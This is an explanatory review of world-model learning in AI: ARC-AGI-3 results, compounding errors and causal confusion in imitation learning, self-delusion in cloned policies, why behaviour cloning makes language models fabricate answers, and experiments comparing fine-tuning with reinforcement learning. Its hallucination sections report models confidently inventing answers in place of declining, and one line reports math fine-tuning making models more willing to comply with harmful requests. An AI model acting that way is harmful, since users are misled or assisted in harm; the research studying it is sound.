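The theorem's premise is about goals in a familiar environment. A harder test is to put an agent in an unfamiliar one and see whether it can work out what its actions do. In AutumnBench, a 2025 benchmark, the agent first explores a small grid world without any goal or reward, then has to predict hidden parts of the scene, plan, or notice that a rule has changed. In the first published comparison, people did better than the three leading models tested.

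ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) tests learning and acting together, using new turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves and plan with it. The games use no language or outside knowledge. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers game replays from 160 attempts by the two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. One of the three common kinds of failure it describes is "True Local Effect, False World Model". A delivery robot would fail this way if it correctly noticed that a button opened a door but then formed the wrong idea of how the building worked.

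Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best AI systems | below 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figure is from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 per cent, using a system that anyone can download and run offline.

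Part of the early failure had little to do with modelling. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. This tripled the score without changing the weights. The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again and again. The theorem's policies take in the whole history, so a model that keeps its reasoning and the same model without it count as different agents.

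Some developers have made the world model explicit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, in which a model can have a second component write the game's rules as a program, try to refute the program, and plan with it. Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public games. These are weaker evidence than the unpublished games because developers can study them in advance. Another system, Retrodict, requires a proposed rule to reproduce everything that has happened so far before the agent uses a move on it. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent on unpublished games with only a way to keep its own reasoning added, so a separate component of this kind evidently isn't necessary.

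These results show that current systems can now learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it, at least in small games, and without any change to their weights. They don't establish the theorem's premise, because the theorem requires competence at many goals in the same environment and each game has only one, which its designers chose. To test the premise directly, researchers could give a model new goals in a game it has finished, including some that no sensible player would pursue, and compare the rules implied by its choices with the real ones.

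## Whether watching is enough or a learner must act

The best systems on ARC-AGI-3 worked out each game by making moves and seeing what happened. Pretraining and behaviour cloning provide only records of what somebody else did. Researchers have identified several ways such records can fall short, some of which matter more for robots and others more for text.

### Small errors that compound

A robot that learned by copying a guide can make more mistakes on its own trips than its error rate on the guide's trips suggests. Suppose that rate is one wrong action per thousand steps, and a trip takes 100 steps. If the rate held on the robot's own trips, it would average 0.1 mistakes per trip. But one wrong turn can put the robot in a corridor the guide never entered. The recordings don't cover that corridor, so the robot may keep choosing wrongly until the trip ends.

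Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Write $C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a trip, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy, $T$ the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the learner's error rate in the situations the expert visits. Then

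$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be as high as 10, a hundred times the first estimate. This worst case occurs when all the errors come at the start. For example, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a rate of 0.1 on the first step and zero afterwards. If an error on the first step ruins all 100 steps, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is the same at every step and the robot never recovers from an error, the expected cost is about 4.9.

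Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first clones the expert's demonstrations. It then makes trips of its own, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add these answers to the original data, train a new policy on everything and repeat. If the resulting policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it visits itself, then

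$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the same numbers give an extra cost of 0.1. If the robot can fall down a flight of stairs, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the guarantee assumes a low error rate is achievable in those situations, and that it promises nothing for a limited amount of data. Labelling every situation also takes a lot of an expert's time, so a later version, ThriftyDAgger, asks for help only when the situation looks new or the robot seems likely to fail.

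### When the length of the task stops mattering

The $T^2$ bound suggested that cloning would fail on long tasks, such as generating a language model's answer, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that much of the penalty comes from counting errors step by step.

Follow the clone and the guide through the same trip. Until they first choose differently, they have been in the same places, so the chance $p$ of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is steering. If $R$ is the largest possible total reward, the clone loses at most $R \times p$. The older analysis in effect allowed $p$ to be as large as $\varepsilon T$. Foster and colleagues proved that training with the logarithmic loss, the one used for language models, limits $p$ directly. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation,

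$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is expected reward, $\hat\pi$ the clone, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among, $n$ the number of demonstrated trips and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the trip doesn't appear. In the building with four rooms and two doors in each, there are 16 fixed policies. After 1,000 trips, with $\delta = 0.05$, the clone loses at most about 5 per cent of $R$, whether a trip takes ten steps or ten thousand. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the clones worse relative to the expert. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

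One condition of the theorem is that the learner uses the same network at every step, as language models do. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows in proportion to the length of the task, and so does the possible loss. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. When the theorem's conditions hold, no interactive method can improve on cloning in general. But that comparison counts a whole annotated trip the same as a whole demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each annotated situation instead, and proves that asking the expert then beats cloning when the learner can recover from mistakes with little loss.

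The hardest condition to meet is that the learner's network must be able to represent the expert exactly, which no network can do for all the text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that errors can build up again when this condition isn't met. Even if a good model is available, next-token prediction may produce one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. The same limit applies to any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, including those used in interactive imitation. The training data contain enough information to avoid it, but the method that does so takes an impractical amount of computation. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much error builds up in a particular language model.

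Robots face a harsher version of this problem because many of their actions are continuous. A copied steering angle is never exactly right, so the clone's action differs from the expert's at once and $p$ is 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a machine that damps out small disturbances by itself. In the proof, the learner has too little data to tell which of two machines it is controlling, and copying the expert closely enough makes one of them unstable. The result covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time, with at most some fixed random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and so can "action chunking", in which a robot commits to several movements before taking in new observations.

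In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that chunking helps more by compensating for the policy's lack of memory than by limiting compounding errors, which many roboticists had assumed was the reason. They trained policies that saw only the last two camera frames, using demonstrations from automated experts. When the expert relied on memory, the policies needed to act in chunks. When the expert used only the current situation, policies generally did best if they looked again after every movement. On a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding errors had a much smaller effect than changing the expert. Human demonstrators always use memory, so a policy trained on their demonstrations lacks some of the information that explains their choices. When policies received a long enough history as input, chunking no longer helped.

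### The brake light

Most robot policies see only a frame or two, because a longer history can make a cloned policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with an imaginary car whose camera can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light turns on one frame after the driver starts braking and off one frame after the driver stops. If the driver brakes for 20 frames at a time, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on only two frames each time. A policy that learns this rule never starts to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after braking starts. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

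Something similar happens in realistic driving simulations. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained one network with a record of the car's recent positions and another without it. The network with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better, scoring 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better. But it drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions, so a developer who looked only at the prediction score would have chosen the worse driver.

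More data can help if some of it contradicts the shortcut. The first frame of every stop contradicts the brake-light rule, but each stop has only one such frame. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, policies that could see their previous action needed many more demonstrations than the others, or never caught up. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller whose shortcut no amount of data would remove, because the controller can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. The paper calls this family of failures "a standing hazard" of imitation learning, because each case has needed its own fix or an expert on call.

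De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act with any of its inputs switched off, then finding out which inputs matter. They either let versions with different inputs switched off act and compare their rewards, or ask the expert about the situations in which the versions disagree most. This needs far fewer questions than DAgger, but it still needs information that isn't in the recordings. The simplest test would be to switch the light on by hand and see whether the driver brakes.

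### When a model takes its own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) identifies a problem that remains even if a model that imitates an expert predicts the expert perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize is, correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that a prize always follows. If the model chooses a box itself, it has to pick at random. But it predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is only 50 per cent, because in every recording the choice of box revealed where the prize was.

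The model mistakenly treats its own action as evidence about the hidden fact. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $a$ is the action, the model uses $P(\theta \mid a)$, which is correct when the expert acts. When the model acts, it should use $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$, the probability of $\theta$ given that someone set the action without knowing $\theta$. Here, that is the same as the probability of $\theta$ before the action.

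Ortega and colleagues also tried a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 on its first turn and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability that lever 3 is the best becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.33$$

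which is higher than the 0.2 it started from, even though the lever has just failed. Leaving out the factors for the expert's choice gives the correct answer, 0.08. In one published run, the model pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns, although it paid out only five times and lever 1 was the best. With the correction, all three published runs settled on lever 1.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. In most text, someone who writes "cheeseburgers are on the menu" has read the menu, so the sentence is good evidence about what the restaurant serves, but it is no evidence if the model wrote it. They imagine a customer correcting a chatbot twice, only for it to go back to cheeseburgers. The effect is small when the context reveals the hidden fact, for example if the customer pastes in the menu.

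Their remedy resembles DAgger in that an expert supplies the right action after the learner has made its own choice, but it serves a different purpose. A clone that could predict the expert's actions exactly would gain little from DAgger, whereas self-delusion persists however powerful the model is and however much data it has. They considered how to avoid self-delusion using recordings alone an open problem.

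### Copying people who know more

This leads to an explanation of why language models make things up. Leo Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* starts from the fact that people ask questions only about what they don't know. Suppose the guide reads on his phone whether each parcel is for the lab or the kitchen, and the robot can't see the phone. The guide never asks where to go, so the clone never asks either. It picks a destination at random and sets off as confidently as the guide did. In general, the probability that the clone gives to an action $x$ is

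$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $h$ is whatever the guide knew and the clone doesn't. Drawing an action from this formula is the same as first inventing a value of $h$ and then acting on it as if it were true. The reverse can happen too. A model that knows more than the people it copies will look up facts it already has, and may then ignore them.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) applies a similar argument, which he credits to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, to supervised fine-tuning. Developers can't tell which example answers rely on information the model already has. When the model has the information, it learns to use it, but when it doesn't, it learns to produce a plausible answer anyway and may do the same on other questions. Reinforcement learning can penalise wrong answers, so it can teach the model to say "I don't know", provided the model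 sometimes says so already.

Some fabrication would probably occur without this mechanism. The Decoder reported that in a 2023 talk Schulman also listed cases where a model continues an earlier mistake or guesses wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a well-calibrated language model must make up some facts of certain kinds. A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, fine-tuned models fabricated less than both the pretrained models and those trained further with human feedback. Another replied that the advantage over the models trained with human feedback held only for the largest model.

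Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the copying explanation against two others. They fine-tuned small language models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't. Accuracy on other facts the models already knew rose to 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as they learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy didn't fall. They then taught the models the countries of made-up places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. If the damage came from learning to answer regardless of knowledge, both kinds should have done equal harm. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy by up to 39 points and the codes by at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar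 names.

That is good evidence against the copying explanation for the errors they measured, but they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions whose answers the model never knew, and the experiment did not measure errors on those.

The AA-Omniscience test, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, reports 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

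Developers pretrain all leading language models on text by people who mostly knew what they were writing about. If that alone made a model guess when it doesn't have the answer, no such model could have a rate as low as 4 per cent. The spread in rates therefore shows that pretraining by imitation doesn't determine the rate by itself. It doesn't show which later stage lowers the rate, because the companies use different data, rewards and instructions to the model. The rate also doesn't measure overall accuracy. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest makes about 18 false statements, as does one that gets 40 right and guesses on 30 per cent of the rest.

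Nor does a high rate prove that a model had too little reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. A model that gives its best answer a probability $p$ of being right gains by answering whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure, but with $c = 0$ it should always guess, and reinforcement learning will teach it to. Training a model not to answer when it is unsure seems feasible, since *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models were less confident in invented facts than in learned ones. A direct test of Schulman's argument would fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on answers, train other copies by reinforcement learning with different values of $c$, and compare how often they guess.

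### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

These arguments all concern what a learner can extract from a fixed set of records. A learner that can act later may need to extract much less from them. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at DeepMind and Stanford, 2023) asks whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments and then doing new ones.

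Their formal argument involves many systems of connected variables, each wired differently. In every demonstration, an expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first part is a fixed routine, so a clone can easily copy it. Carrying out the routine on a new system gives the clone all the information it needs about that system. It can then, in principle, choose the right action, although it still has to generalise from the demonstrations to results it has never seen.

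Lampinen and colleagues tested this with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An agent learned only by behaviour cloning, from episodes in which D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D had the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to make E as large as possible. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's much more closely than did simpler rules such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value of E or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables and a signal showing which five mattered, the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination before.

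They then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The task was to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the answer was always one of two of these properties. Chinchilla could generalise to the third, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

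Explanations can also resolve ambiguities in the data. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in shape, colour and texture, so the agent couldn't tell which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and the same method worked for colour and texture. Adding an explanation to the driving data, such as "I braked because of the pedestrian", might therefore have part of the same effect as covering the dashboard.

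Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference, argues that a system which only fits observed data can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data needn't be purely observational. Someone who reads a scientific paper is still learning from the results of an experiment, and the web contains many experiments and debugging sessions with explanations attached.

This result is consistent with that of Ortega and colleagues, because the two groups studied different experts. The expert with the boxes knew where the prize was, but the record didn't show how it knew, whereas the expert with the five variables began each episode knowing no more than the clone and recorded everything it learned. Passive learning worked where the record contained the reasons for the expert's choices. Much human writing lacks those reasons, since authors often leave out their failed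 attempts and what they knew beforehand.

Lampinen and colleagues also set limits on the claim. Their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the agents had few experiments to choose from. The agent has to be able to intervene when tested, because watching a new system wasn't enough. The researchers expect that models will generally learn more robust strategies if they act for themselves during training. The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show how much of that ability comes from passive training, since current models also learn by reinforcement. Chinchilla is better evidence because it had never learned from the results of its own actions.

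## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

Imitation can teach a model to experiment, at least in small causal puzzles. To teach a language model a skill, developers can fine-tune it on example answers or reward its own successful attempts. Experiments in 2026 traced much of the difference in how well these two methods generalise to the data that each usually gets. In 2025 many researchers had come to believe that reward teaches skills that transfer to new cases, whereas fine-tuning teaches only the examples.

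### A card game with a new rule

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan for the belief that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always states which rule applies. For example, a king, a nine, a three and a two make 24 as 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 under the training rule, and as (13 − 9) × 3 × 2 under the test rule. In the other task, the model follows written instructions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and is tested with relative ones such as "slightly right".

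This is close to the controlled test needed to check Sutton's claim about gradient descent. A model that reads the rule in the prompt and a model that always counts a king as 10 do equally well on the training hands, and their results differ only under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues first gave the model some supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that point with either more fine-tuning or RL, using equal amounts of computation. They also tested changes in appearance by switching from black suits to red and from New York to other cities.

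| Test | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in images, new suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

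RL raised every score and further fine-tuning lowered every one. But RL's gains under the new card rule were small, and the RL model still failed on about 85 per cent of hands. The largest fall in the table, from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, occurred because the starting model could already use relative directions and fine-tuning on compass directions destroyed that ability. This is better described as forgetting than as a failure to transfer, so the experiment doesn't separate applying a new skill to new cases from keeping an old one.

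RL's results also depended on its set-up. A program checked each answer, and the model could see the result and try again. With the same total computation, RL improved the model's score under the new rule by 0.48 points when it had one try and by 5.99 points when it had ten. Without the initial fine-tuning, every RL run failed, because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to reward. When RL started from a model that had been fine-tuned too much, the model never recovered the ability to apply the new rule.

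### Why practice forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models lose old skills when trained on a new task with reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. RL improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged, while models trained with SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills.

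To find out why, they built a much smaller case. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers "4" and "8" are equally correct. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the network's outputs on the new task had moved from its original outputs. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

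$$D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before fine-tuning, $\pi$ the policy afterwards, $x$ the input and $y$ a possible output. The divergence is zero if the policies agree, and large if the new policy has nearly stopped giving answers that the old one favoured. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 per cent in the language models.

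How much the weights changed was a much poorer predictor, accounting for 34 to 58 per cent in the small network, depending on the measure. This counts against the idea that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues did see RL leave many weights untouched, but they traced this to rounding, because the usual number format was too coarse to record very small updates. With a finer format, the effect disappeared and performance stayed the same.

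RL keeps the outputs close to the original ones because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose the network sees a 4 in a task where "4" and "8" both count as correct, and answers "9" with probability 0.5, "4" with probability 0.4 and "8" with probability 0.1. In the ideal case, RL eliminates "9" and keeps the other two in proportion, at 0.8 and 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning with "8" as the only label produces a network that always answers "8". Both networks are perfectly accurate, but the fine-tuned one has moved much further from the original, with a KL(new‖original) of 2.30 compared with 0.69 for RL.

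Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the basic RL method converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one by this swapped measure. In the small network, the swapped measure predicted forgetting almost as well as the original, at 93 per cent.

Their controls suggest that staying close to the original model's outputs protects old skills, however a model achieves it. For the parity task, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Fine-tuning on the answers of a network already trained with RL gave the same trade-off as RL. They also tested whether RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like full RL, while one that learned from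 another model's right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and set out to explain it. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy and $\pi$ is the model's policy, SFT minimises the divergence $D(\pi^* \| \pi)$ and the usual form of RL minimises $D(\pi \| \pi^*)$. In practice, the difference is whether the training samples come from the ideal policy or from the model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). SFT's objective heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the ideal policy does, so SFT is commonly expected to preserve more of what the model could already do, contrary to these findings.

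In simulations where the model was a single bell curve that had to shift from an old task towards a new one, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserved slightly more of the old task than reinforcement learning (RL) did. When overlap with the new task reached 0.9, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task and RL had lost 0.70. RL preserved more when the model had a separate curve for each task. It moved the curve for the new task and left the other largely alone, while SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A language model with many separate skills is arguably more like the second simulation.

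Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers that the models had given before training, and the models still forgot more than they did under RL. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, because by Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning those answers are the closest possible target. The models probably forgot more because two passes over a fixed set of answers pull a model towards those particular answers instead of the whole range they came from. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially, and it takes less compute than collecting them at every step, as RL does.

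### Longer training and better examples

How well a model retains old skills doesn't show whether imitation can teach it new ones that transfer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, using models that had only been pretrained and so had less earlier fine-tuning to lose. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model, keeping only solutions with correct answers.

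After one epoch (one pass through the data), the results matched those of earlier studies. The model got much better at mathematics and only a little better at other reasoning, and it got worse at following instructions. Training then continued for eight epochs. Scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. The model's answers became very long during the dip and shortened as the scores recovered. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model's score rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent, although all its fine-tuning examples were mathematical.

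The content of the examples mattered as much as the number of epochs. The table compares the same model trained for eight epochs on different sets of about 20,000 examples.

| Training examples | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
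| The same, with only the final solutions | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics with human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The human-written solutions were short, and some left out steps. A researcher who used only those would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. In the game in the last row, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge. The habit of trying something, checking it and going back presumably carried over to science and programming. This fits the finding that passive learning works when the record includes the reasons for each choice.

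Smaller models gained much less from the same mathematics data. The model with 1.7 billion parameters improved little or got worse on every test, and kept writing very long answers. It had apparently copied the length of the reasoning without learning how to use it. Training on the mathematics data also made the larger models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and this effect was much stronger when the examples included the long reasoning than when they gave only the solutions.

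Performance on unfamiliar tasks doesn't always dip and then rise. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites a study by Jin and colleagues in which it rose and then fell, possibly because the tasks were different. The survey also cites Lin and colleagues, who found that SFT on worked reasoning can generalise better than RL if the prompts are varied enough. This matters for the card game, where every training prompt stated the same rule. If a king had counted as 13 in some of them, a model that ignored the rule would have got those hands wrong.

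Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same questions with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to reward design. The results were similar when the worked reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, which complicates the comparison because the student was then imitating a model that had learned to reason through RL.

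### Equal numbers of attempts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that most comparisons give RL far more data. In RL the model makes several attempts at every question, while in SFT it typically sees one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and measured its average score on twelve tests in other subjects, such as science, planning and Chinese-language knowledge.

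RL, with eight attempts per question, raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. The answers for SFT came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The SFT set then grew to about 138,000 examples, matching the total number of attempts in RL.

| Source of the SFT examples | One answer per question | About 138,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
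| The RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained copy, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With matched data from the RL-trained copy, SFT scored 43.8, the same as RL, and the mixture scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is only about one standard error, and the researchers ran each training once, so it is safer to treat the results as a tie. A repeat with Qwen3-8B gave a similar result, with 42.5 for RL and 42.6 for the best mixture, which this time was half and half.

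About 98,600 of the 138,000 attempts had wrong final answers. Training on only the 39,600 correct ones brought SFT close to RL, and adding the wrong ones closed the rest of the gap. Hou and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt can still contain good intermediate steps. Repeating a smaller set of attempts until the computation matched gave worse results, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

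That seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues, who found that eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000. Their examples were long and came from a different, larger model, so the student model may have needed several passes to learn an unfamiliar way of reasoning. If so, Hou and colleagues, who trained for only one pass, may have underestimated how much a model could learn from Qwen3-14B's answers.

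More attempts also bring in rarer methods. Hou and colleagues used another model to label the mathematical methods in each attempt and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets covered more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new problems. A theorem about a very simple transformer supports this explanation. If each question has $K$ valid methods, SFT generalises to methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the examples, and gives the right answer at most half the time on problems that need a method with a share below $1/K$. RL learns all the methods equally. But the theorem assumes that RL follows the exact average reward, as if it had tried every method, whereas in practice RL must sample a rare method before it can reinforce it.

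RL also learns only from questions on which some attempts succeed and others fail, so in effect it selects questions of medium difficulty. Hou and colleagues note that *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to this selection, and therefore proposes filtering SFT data. In Hou and colleagues' own experiment, dropping the questions that RL had never solved improved SFT's general reasoning.

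Three of the twelve tests account for about four-fifths of RL's average gain. One of them, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. The original model scored 9.2 per cent, RL raised this to 45.7, and SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question lowered it to 1.1. Scores no better than guessing suggest that the model often failed to give answers in a form that could be scored, so some of RL's gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

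Even so, the table separates the training method from the source of the examples, which earlier comparisons had changed together. With matched amounts of examples from the RL-trained copy, switching from RL to SFT made a difference of 0.1 points. With SFT, switching the source from the RL-trained copy to Qwen3-14B lowered the average by 7 points, although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model. So the source of the examples mattered much more here than the training objective.

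The result is still only a qualified success for imitation, because the best examples came from a copy of the model that had already been trained with RL. Copying followed trial and error, as it did for Henrich's Arctic hunters. The RL-trained copy also started from the same weights as the student, so its answers were closer to what the student might have written.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

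RL generalised much better than SFT in one experiment where models had to judge their own work. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with RL to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones, and another with SFT on examples that included checking and retrying. The two did about equally well at multiplying three-digit numbers by five-digit ones, where RL scored 92 per cent and SFT 94. With six-digit numbers in place of the five-digit ones, RL scored 90 per cent and SFT 49, and with nine-digit numbers, RL scored 34 per cent and SFT 0.

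Zhao and colleagues describe each model with three probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $a$ the chance that the model accepts a correct attempt, and $r$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one and tries again. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p\,a}{1 - \big[\,p(1-a) + (1-p)\,r\,\big]}$$

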